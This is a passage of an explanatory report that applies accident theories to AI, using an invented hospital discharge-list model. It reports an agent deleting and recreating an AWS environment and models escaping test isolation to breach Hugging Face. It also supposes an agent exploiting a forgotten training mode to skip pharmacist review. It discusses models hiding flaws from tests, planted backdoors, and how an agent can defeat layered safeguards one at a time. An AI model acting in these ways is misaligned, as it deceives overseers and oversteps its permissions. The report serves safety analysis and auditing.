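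These faults were easier to separate from the model than a learned flaw would have been, because a serving fault depends on the machine, while a learned flaw exists in every copy with the same parameters. The last two faults did not affect Claude on other companies' platforms, and the code that reproduced the compiler bug gave correct results on ordinary processors. Engineers who suspect a serving fault can therefore run the same prompts on the same parameters elsewhere and compare the answers. Once Anthropic's engineers had found the causes, they could undo each change without retraining.

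### Auditing models for planted behaviours

To measure how well people or programs can find learned flaws, researchers need models whose flaws they already know. Since 2025, several groups have used auditing games, in which they train a hidden behaviour into a model and then see whether an auditor can discover it. The largest set of such models covered here is *AuditBench* (2026), with 56. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country, and has also learned not to admit it.

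The auditor in *AuditBench* is an AI agent with a choice of tools. It did best with black-box tools, which examine only a model's answers, and especially with other models that wrote varied prompts for it to try. White-box tools, which examine the calculations inside the model, sometimes helped. The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, which was harder to find if the model had learned it from demonstrations rather than from documents describing it.

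*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a promising method that worked on all seven of the AuditBench models it was tried on. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed the planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. This made the experiment clean, but it also meant the method was tested only on flaws that were easier to find. The fishing-trip flaw, at 8.7%, would have been excluded.

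Other researchers look inside models for signs of a particular change. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that a student model's new preference for an animal depended mostly on a shift in its internal activity along one direction. Undoing that shift removed more than half of the behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), researchers identified such traits from the changes to a student's parameters, without seeing the training data. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found early evidence that a model's internal activity before narrow training can help predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards.

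These results partly support Reason's position, because researchers can look for a weakness without guessing its trigger by reading the changes to a model's parameters. But the traits were simple, and researchers could compare each model with the version before training. Auditors in these games also know there is something to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether tools that find planted behaviours will do as well with natural ones. An auditor who found nothing in the hospital's model could not tell whether it had no serious learned flaws or a hundred.

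### Is a learned flaw a latent condition?

The hospital has now had two faults with the same result, one in the retrieval program and one in the model.

| | Limit of fifty entries | Learned reading of "held" |
|---|---|---|
| How did it arise? | An engineer chose it | Training produced it from one ward's records |
| Where is it? | One number in one program | Spread over many parameters |
| What activates it? | Any file with an important early note and more than fifty later entries | Notes with that word, perhaps only some of the time |
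| Can anyone find it without the trigger? | Yes, by reading the settings | Only in simple cases so far |
| How can engineers correct it? | By changing the number | By retraining the model, then testing it again for new flaws |

The flaw in the first row is closer to a dormant fault than a latent condition, because Reason used "latent condition" for the results of decisions, and nobody decided that "held" should mean "leave out". It is an unusual dormant fault, though, because it has no location. The latent conditions are the decisions around it. The supplier trained the model on one ward's records and accepted a good average score, and the hospital began using it without testing how it handled different words for a pause. People could have questioned all three decisions without knowing anything about the model's parameters.

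The analogy between learned flaws and latent conditions is weakest on detection. An inspector usually has to find an input that triggers a learned flaw, which is the search that Reason hoped to avoid. SNAFUcatchers' description of dark debt fits better here, since the flaw may well have been unrecognisable when it arose. But dark debt mainly comes from interactions between parts, and a learned flaw is inside one part.

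Reason's advice to deal with types of weakness still helps. A tester who knows that models can misread unfamiliar wording could rewrite 200 notes about paused drugs in ten ways and check whether each drug returns to the list. That test would probably expose the trouble with "held", even though nobody had suspected that word. The hospital could also rely less on finding the flaw, since the STPA requirement that a named clinician decide about every paused drug would catch this omission too.

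## Whether AI-written code adds hidden faults faster than they are found

Suppose the hypothetical hospital asks an AI coding tool to replace its old retrieval program. The tool writes a new one in an afternoon, but the engineer would need a week to read it properly and has only a morning. If this is happening at many companies, they may be adding dormant faults faster than anyone finds them.

That claim combines three different problems, which the new program could show:

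- The program sorts dates as if they were words, so 10 March comes before 2 March and it sometimes drops the wrong entries. A careful reviewer would have caught this.
- The program works, but nobody at the hospital knows how. When it stops at three in the morning, the engineer on call has to work it out from the beginning.
- To save time, the program keeps a copy of each patient's file for an hour. Another team has just begun to let doctors correct their notes until the patient leaves. Both changes are sensible, but together they allow the pharmacist to approve a list based on a note that the doctor has since corrected.

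Only the last of these is dark debt in the strict sense, and only if nobody could have recognised the danger when it arose. The sorting error is an ordinary defect. Lack of understanding makes every fault slower to repair, but it is not itself a fault in the software. Reviewing each program more carefully would fix the dates but would probably miss the outdated copy.

### How much code AI writes

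The highest figures come from companies that sell AI tools. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In April, Google's chief executive wrote in *Cloud Next '26* (Pichai, 2026) that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it.

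Both figures are self-reported, and Pichai did not explain how Google counts AI-generated code or how closely its engineers read it. An outside estimate is much lower. Fortune (2026) reported in January on a study in *Science* that found AI wrote about 29% of US Python functions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on review comes from one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues usually review before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

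| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share that the company labelled as AI-written | Near zero | About 90% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
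| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. Under their stricter assumptions, He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase, about 1.5 times, to AI. Developers chose when to start using the tools, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The number of pull requests across the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew much more slowly. If the share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32% over the same period, the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

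When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, AI-written changes were just as likely as human-written ones to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more comments. The decline in review seems to have affected all code, including code people wrote themselves.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a larger study, found something similar. It examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests in each quarter. Human comments per thousand lines fell for changes with and without detectable AI use. This suggests that reviewers paid less attention, although longer code would also lower the figure. Some of the changes without detectable AI use probably involved AI too. The share of changes with a human review stayed at about 80% for those with no sign of AI, and was typically eight percentage points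 lower for the others. That gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

### What a flat revert rate can show

Despite the thinner review, the share of the company's pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Engineers revert a change when they notice it has caused trouble. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the next two weeks than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

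That seems right for faults that cause failures quickly, but nobody has a reason to revert a change while its fault is dormant. Suppose a team used to merge 1,000 changes a month, of which 20 broke something at once and ten contained dormant faults. With AI it merges 2,000, of which 40 break something at once and 40 contain dormant faults. Its revert rate is 2% both times, although each change is now twice as likely to contain a dormant fault. Revert rates would have missed CrowdStrike's mismatched field for five months and Knight Capital's misplaced counter for seven years.

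Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues had no records that could show whether developers were clearing out old defects or repairing new ones. They acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and difficulties with later maintenance.

Their review of other research found mixed evidence on code quality. Their own earlier study of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that it sped up open-source projects for a while but made their code more complex in the long run. Popescu and colleagues found that developers rewrite code by AI agents more often, and Liu and colleagues found that AI-generated code introduces technical debt. But Borg and colleagues found no maintainability penalty in a controlled experiment where developers extended code that others had written with AI help. Field data may reflect differences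 in who chooses to use AI and for which tasks, a problem that an experiment handles better. But such an experiment can show only whether the next developer can work with the code, not whether a fault will appear in it after three years.

### Who understands the code when it breaks

Code review also spreads knowledge, because the reviewer learns what the new code does, but a reviewer who approves code without comment learns very little. Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* calls the resulting gap in understanding "comprehension debt", much the same idea as cognitive debt. By Woods' theorem, no single engineer fully understood a large system before AI either, so it is more useful to ask whether the whole team now understands less than it did.

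There are some signs that AI-written code adds hidden faults faster than they are found. A study by Martin-Lopez and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that AI assistance weakens developers' understanding of their code and their sense of owning it. One employee quoted by Anthropic described a similar loss of understanding on days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

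AI can also supply some of the missing understanding. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. By Anthropic's account, Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, which would normally take two or three days. An organisation that relies on this help should plan for outages in which the AI tool is also unavailable. Otherwise it has created another strange loop, like the one at Travis CI, where engineers normally needed their own service to repair it.

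### Outages that the press linked to AI tools

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour outage. Amazon replied that a user had caused the outage by misconfiguring access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the outage affected one service, a tool customers use to track spending, in one of 39 regions, and denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage at AWS. The company now requires peer review for access to live systems.

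Amazon's explanation matches Reason's account, with the excessive permission as the latent condition. The agent may still be partly to blame, because a person with the same permission might have hesitated before deleting everything.

The dispute resumed in March 2026, after Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, one of which lasted six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes two versions of an internal document that the Financial Times had seen. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and the second left this out. Amazon answered that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool, in which an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg also cites CNBC's report that a senior Amazon executive had told staff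 that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. Both accounts could be true, because Amazon could be worried about the risks of generative AI even if they did not cause that week's outages.

The wiki page is a good example of a latent condition. It was harmless while nobody relied on it, and an experienced colleague might have known it was out of date. But neither Amazon case shows a dormant fault in AI-written code.

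The decline in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, in spring 2026 may be a closer example. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints to three changes, one of which is described in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). On 26 March, the company began clearing Claude's older reasoning from any session that had been idle for over an hour. This was supposed to happen once, but a bug repeated it at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. A quick test would not catch the bug because it appeared only after an hour's pause. Fortune had reported in January that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code, so a model may well have written this change, but that is only a guess.

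Surveys do not settle the matter either. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports that four in five organisations have had outages because of AI code. But almost any large body of code eventually causes an outage. If one change in 10,000 caused an outage, whether AI or a person wrote it, about 80% of organisations that had each merged 16,000 AI-written changes would have had at least one outage from them. A useful survey would compare outages per change for AI-written and human-written code.

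### A simple model of the stock of faults

Whether hidden faults accumulate depends on how many new ones developers write, what share of them reviewers catch, and how quickly engineers remove the rest. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates for any real company.

Suppose developers write 100 new faults a week and review catches 80% of them, so 20 get through. Engineers also find and remove 5% of the existing stock each week. The stock stops changing when 5% of it equals 20, which happens at 400 faults. In general,

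faults that persist = new faults per week × share missed in review / share of the stock removed per week.

Now suppose AI doubles the number of new faults, and the overloaded reviewers catch only 60%. Then 80 faults get through each week, and the stock settles at 1,600.

| Case | New faults a week | Caught in review | Stock removed each week | Faults that persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 80% | 5% | 400 |
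| Twice the faults, same quality of review | 200 | 80% | 5% | 800 |
| Twice the faults, weaker review | 200 | 60% | 5% | 1,600 |
| Twice the faults, better review | 200 | 90% | 5% | 400 |
| Twice the faults, weaker review, faster removal | 200 | 60% | 20% | 400 |
| Twice the faults, better review, faster removal | 200 | 90% | 10% | 200 |

The stock of hidden faults changes slowly. If conditions moved from the first case to the third, it would reach about 980 faults after three months and 1,520 after a year. Many companies adopted AI agents too recently to have felt the full effect, whether good or bad.

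The model treats all faults as equally easy to find. In practice, engineers remove the easy ones first, so those that remain are harder and harder to find. The model also leaves out interactions, whose number can grow faster than the code. The company that He and colleagues studied went from about 500 code repositories to over 1,000 between 2024 and 2026, which raised the number of possible pairs of repositories from about 125,000 to 500,000. Most of those pairs will never interact, and AI was not the only reason for the growth, but reviewers who look at one change at a time will seldom consider them.

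### The case that AI removes faults faster

AI can also speed up both of the processes that reduce the stock of hidden faults. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed code change at Anthropic. The company looked back at the bugs that human engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai, and estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of them before release.

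Suppose AI review in the model catches a third of the faults that people miss. If people still catch 80% of 200 new faults, the two together catch about 87%, and the stock of hidden faults settles at about 530 instead of 800. If people catch only 60%, the two together catch about 73%, and the stock settles at about 1,070. AI review helps in both cases, but a company loses much of the benefit if it has people review less because of AI. At He and colleagues' company, AI review partly replaced human review.

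Anthropic's estimate comes from its own analysis of bugs it already knew about, and the company does not report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised. A reviewer and an author based on the same model may also miss the same faults, which would be a common-cause failure. But reviewers can improve quickly. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its review tool on the changes behind Claude Code's decline. With Opus 4.7 and enough of the surrounding code, the tool found the bug that made Claude forgetful, but with the older Opus 4.6 it did not. The need for surrounding code suggests that AI review could also find some harmful interactions, if companies give the tool the code on both sides of them.

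AI also makes tedious maintenance more practical. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, work that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. At He and colleagues' company, changes devoted to tests, documentation, updates and cleanup grew as fast as pull requests overall, so developers had not neglected this work for new features. Pichai writes that agents and engineers at Google completed a complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. Migration, which moves old code to a new form, can clear out the kind of old code that caused Knight Capital's trading failure, but it can also remove a safeguard that users do not know about, as happened with the UK flight-plan software.

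AI tools now find old security flaws in large numbers, and fixing them faster carries risks. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in one monthly update in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. In November, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, the bank JPMorgan and the National Security Agency within about a week. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* reports that Senator Mark Warner and others thought hurried fixes were probably to blame. Their suspicion was informed but did not come from an investigation.

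Microsoft's outage seems to have begun with a repair. According to the blogger Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, the company's initial report traced the outage to a fix that engineers had installed in July on the servers in front of Microsoft 365. The fix contained a bug, dormant for over three months, that locked up the servers under a certain kind of load. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. That statement doesn't establish whether people or AI wrote the July fix, although Woodruff assumes that people did.

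Faster removal would still help even if some repairs added new faults. In the model's fifth case, if one repair in ten added a fault, the stock of hidden faults would settle at about 440 instead of 400. But where the new faults are matters more than how many there are. One bad repair on servers that every customer depends on can do more damage than hundreds of old faults in programs that few people use.

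## Where the accounts stop applying to AI

Reason, SNAFUcatchers and Leveson wrote mainly about systems in which nothing was trying to get past the safeguards. AI can break four assumptions that their accounts make to different degrees: safeguards fail for mostly separate reasons, the gaps in them line up by chance, nobody is hiding the fault, and the fault eventually causes an event that somebody notices.

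Kroll and colleagues warn against treating AI as an alien technology that needs a new theory of safety. They have a point, because engineers had met versions of all four problems before language models existed. But some of the older accounts fit these problems better than others.

### Alignment techniques with shared weaknesses

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both describe parts of their safety work as defence in depth, the practice that Reason and Wreathall borrowed from nuclear engineers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how separate the layers are. They took seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making a model behave as its developers intend, and judged which of seven conditions could defeat each one:

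- Developers won't accept the cost of safety in money or performance.
- Models' abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model learns early in training to feign good behaviour.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Narrow training produces broad misbehaviour.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Training for good behaviour has dangerous effects in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
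|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the highly rated ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers against written rules | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the internal activity linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
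| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, and a stronger model learns from the results | 2 in their table, 4 in their discussion |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven conditions. They are also the cheap methods that fit easily into how companies already train models. Debate and representation engineering would complement each other much better, since only dangerous effects in new situations clearly threaten both.

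Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They judged whether a condition could defeat a technique, not how likely it was to do so. Two techniques with the same weakness won't necessarily fail at the same time. They also left out monitoring and safety testing, which are more like Reason's separate slices than three ways of adjusting the same model's parameters are.

### A second model at the hospital

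Suppose the invented hospital buys a second language model from a different supplier. The new model writes its own list from the patient's file, and the pharmacist looks into any difference between the two lists. Managers might expect this to catch almost every omission, because separate companies built the models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models make the same mistakes. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models from different companies.

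More recent models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always err on the same cases.

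The effect on the hospital follows from a short formula. If each model omits a needed drug on a share *p* of lists, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, then both omit it on a share

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

Suppose *p* is 1% and the hospital sends home 20,000 patients a year. The first model then makes 200 omissions.

| Correlation between the models' errors | Omissions the second model exposes | Omissions both models make |
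|---|---|---|
| 0 | 198 | 2 |
| 0.21 | 156 | 44 |
| 0.56 | 87 | 113 |

The second model is still useful in the last row, because it catches 87 omissions that might have harmed someone. But a manager who assumed the models' errors were independent would expect two patients a year to get past both models, when the real number was 113.

The correlation for discharge lists could be quite different from the one for judging answers. Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the tests, as *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found, although an audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) suggests that such mistakes are not the main cause. The correlation also depends on the scoring method. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it fell from 0.43 to 0.21 across models from six companies when the researchers scored the answers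 differently. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) found that most known major errors in translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, came from one model at a time, though its judges did not examine many of the other translations.

Adding more models may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a wrong answer often got more votes. In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 medical cases chosen to make them fail. All seven failed the same 11 cases. Given their individual failure rates, about six shared failures would be expected if the systems failed independently. With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive.

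### What common-cause analysis can absorb

Engineers who study common-cause failures would expect this. In the earlier calculation for the hospital's four steps, 5% of each step's failures had a shared cause. A correlation of 0.56 means that about 56% of one model's omissions are also the other's, so the same method applies with 56% in place of 5%.

People's errors also overlap. In 1986 Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same program independently, and the programs failed on the same inputs substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 48 programs written by AI coding agents. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs had made the same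 geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one program caused more than half of all the failures, and the others averaged about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

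AI makes the shared causes harder to remove. An engineer can give two pumps separate power supplies, but the hospital can't see which texts its two suppliers used for training, let alone separate them. Having different suppliers is weak evidence that two models will fail independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that two copies of one model both failed 90% of the tasks that either failed. Using a different model reduced the overlap, but getting that model from a different company made no clear further difference.

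The hospital could instead choose a weaker model that makes different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found little correlation between the errors of leading models and those of weaker open ones. But the three leading models voting together were right 93.3% of the time, while a larger mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, so a checker's independence does not always make up for its lower accuracy.

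A simpler precaution is to avoid giving both models the same shortened file. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue in which two supposedly separate checks failed together because both had imported the same definitions. Another is to have the second model write its list before it sees the first model's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a trial in which a model gave all of a doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases when it answered after the doctor, but in 3% when it answered first.

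A pharmacist who reads the file herself may be a better check than another model. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with five models on 2,133 written cases. The models agreed with one another more than with doctors, especially when the models were wrong. They missed the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. When a model missed it, an individual doctor named it 30% to 38% of the time. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so today's figures may differ.

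Amoei and colleagues recommend that each hospital count the cases that both checkers get wrong before it relies on the pair. But a reliable count needs many cases. In their invented example, two checkers with independent errors would pass a strict test of independence in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits of 20,000. The larger audit would include every patient the hospital in the example sends home in a year, and the supplier might replace the model before it was finished. The new model could share more of the pharmacist's errors than the old one did, even if it were better.

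### Gaps that an agent looks for

In Reason's model, a hazard gets through when the holes in a system's defences happen to line up. Kroll and colleagues count this among the older models that assume failure is random. That assumption was a usable approximation for most of the outages described earlier. For instance, nobody chose the flight plan that stopped the UK system with the aim of causing an outage.

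An AI agent with a goal can search for a gap and then use it repeatedly. Suppose the hospital asks an agent to get every discharge list approved by noon. Years ago, a programmer added a training mode that marks a list as reviewed without sending it to the pharmacist, and nobody removed it. Staff turn it on by mistake for about one list in 100,000, or once in five years. The agent tries various ways of getting lists approved and keeps those that work. One busy morning it finds the training mode, and from then on it uses that mode for ten late lists a day.

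The number of unreviewed lists rises from one in five years to 3,650 a year, although the gap has not changed. The old rate measured how often people found the gap by accident, so it could not predict how often an agent with a use for the gap would go through it. The agent can do this without any wish to harm patients, because its instructions included the noon deadline but not the pharmacist's review.

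Search also weakens the protection of having several layers. Suppose four independent safeguards each let through one attempt in 100. Random attempts get past all four once in 100 million tries on average. But if an agent can tell which safeguard stopped it, and can keep its progress past the others, it can solve them one at a time, which takes about 100 attempts each, or 400 in total.

The layers are still worth having, because an agent that makes 400 attempts fails about 396 times. If each blocked attempt has even a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance of at least one alert is about 98%. Near misses therefore become more valuable, if people respond to them.

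Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 concerned agents of this kind. In July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in the company's internal cybersecurity tests got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The same month, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. At least in Anthropic's case, ordinary mistakes in a test's settings had lain dormant until agents used them.

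OpenAI's incident also supports the view that organisations often have warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the behaviour back more than two months and called it as much an alignment failure as a security failure. As with the testers' doubts about GPT-4o, outsiders don't know how many similar signs turned out to be harmless.

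Security engineers have long assumed an opponent who looks for the weakest point. They rank a weakness by what someone could do with it, even if it has never caused trouble. STPA can do the same because it ignores probability, which gave the hospital's safety officer too many scenarios to manage but helps here. An analyst can require that no list go out as "reviewed" unless a pharmacist has opened it, without considering whether a tired nurse or an agent might break this rule.

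STPA is harder to apply when an agent changes the system that the analyst drew. OpenAI's models communicated through unauthorised channels, which a diagram of the intended controls would probably not include. The analyst would have to ask which new connections an agent could make, and a hospital would need security specialists to answer that.

Reason's advice on detecting latent conditions still applies well to AI. An inspector who finds the training mode can remove it without predicting who will use it or when. Reason later worried that organisations have too many latent conditions to act on, but that worry now carries less weight for any condition that an agent could find useful.

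### Faults that stay out of sight in tests

The hospital's limit of fifty entries doesn't change when someone looks for it, but a model might respond to signs that someone is testing it. Dung and Mai use the term "deceptive alignment" for cases where a model pretends to share its developers' goals so that they will deploy it or leave it unchanged.

This affects how much passing a set of tests lowers the chance that a model is flawed. Suppose 10% of models have a serious flaw, and the tests expose an ordinary flaw 80% of the time. A model that passes then has a 2.2% chance of being flawed. Now suppose that flawed models recognise most tests and behave well in them, so the same tests expose only 4% of them. A model that passes still has a 9.6% chance of being flawed. A second set of tests would reduce the 2.2% to about 0.4%, but the 9.6% only to about 9.3%.

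Safety inspectors can usually improve their chances of finding a fault by looking harder. If a model's faulty behaviour can change in response to the search, they have to consider, as in security work, what their methods could reveal to the model. They would use test cases that resemble real work, run checks without notice, and rely on records that the model can't alter. They would also check the model's explanation of its own behaviour before accepting it.

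It is very hard to tell whether a model is hiding a given fault. A model can pass its tests and fail in use because the tests left something out. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes did well on standard questions, but most of those weren't about the sea, and nothing suggests that the model was hiding anything.

The hospital could investigate the model that misread "held" by giving it the same notes twice, once in an obvious test and once during ordinary work. If it misread the word both times, it probably wasn't hiding the flaw. If it misread the word only during ordinary work, it might be hiding the flaw, or it might have learned an accidental link between tidy test files and careful answers, and its lists could be identical in either case.

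In 2025, Dung and Mai described the evidence for deceptive alignment as recent and tentative. They also cited Hubinger and colleagues, who planted a hidden trigger in a model and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove it. This shows that a concealed behaviour can survive training, but not that one is likely to arise on its own. The 2026 incidents don't settle that question either. OpenAI's models broke out of their restrictions, but some of the behaviour had been visible for weeks, which is weak evidence against the idea that they were hiding it.

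For a misread word on a discharge list, an ordinary learned flaw is by far the more likely explanation. The hospital has one remedy that works whichever explanation is right. A pharmacist can compare a random sample of real lists with the full files. If the pharmacist chooses the sample after the model has finished, the model has no special test to recognise.

The STAMP accident model can accommodate concealment by an AI, because it can treat concealment as misleading feedback. Reason's pathogens and the STELLA report's dark debt fit less well. Both describe weaknesses that stay hidden until circumstances expose them, and neither account covers a system that hides its weaknesses from inspectors.

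### Harm without an event

Some faults never cause anything that looks like an accident. Kroll and colleagues' health-care model estimated patients' needs from their past spending and allocated extra care to those at high risk. Each score could look reasonable on its own. A Black patient who missed out on extra care could not have known that a better model would have offered it, and the hospital's computers would have shown no error.

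Hiring could go wrong in the same way. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% (0.75 to the twentieth power) if the firms had ranked people at random. Part of the difference may be fair, since good judges would also agree about weak applicants. But the pattern would be hard to notice, because a rejected applicant sees only separate refusals and each firm sees only that its own program is working.

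The invented hospital could have a similar fault. Suppose the model omits a needed drug on 1% of lists, but on 3% when a translator has written some of the notes, as happens for 2,000 of the 20,000 patients. Those 2,000 lists would have 60 omissions a year instead of 20. If nobody catches the omissions and two in 100 of the patients who miss the drug have a clot, the fault causes less than one extra clot a year. Doctors are unlikely to notice a pattern. Someone would have to think of comparing the two groups, and a pharmacist would then have to check about 770 lists from each to detect the difference reliably.

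Slow decline can be just as hard to see. Kroll and colleagues use Sidney Dekker's phrase "drift towards failure" for the way organisations lose their safety discipline. If the hospital's omission rate began at 1% and rose by 0.05 percentage points a month, it would reach 2.8% after three years. A manager who checked 500 lists a month would expect about five omissions in the first month and about five in the second. The rise would show only if the manager compared each month with a fixed starting point, such as the first year's lists, rather than with the month before. Factories have monitored quality this way for about a century, so the hospital would not need a new method.

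The dark debt account is the least useful here, because it relies on an anomaly to reveal the vulnerability and on skilled people to respond. Turner's account has a similar gap, because without a precipitating event his incubation period never ends and people have no occasion to revise their beliefs. Reason's claim that inspectors can find a weakness before an accident still applies, but his proposed test of whether bad ratings went with more accidents does not.

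STAMP works better here because analysts decide at the start which losses matter, and a loss need not be sudden. The hospital could count worse care for one group of patients as a loss, set a constraint that no group's omission rate may exceed 1.5 times the average, and make someone responsible for measuring those rates. However, the hospital would still have to work out which groups to compare, and a general worry about bias was not enough for the developers of the health-care model.
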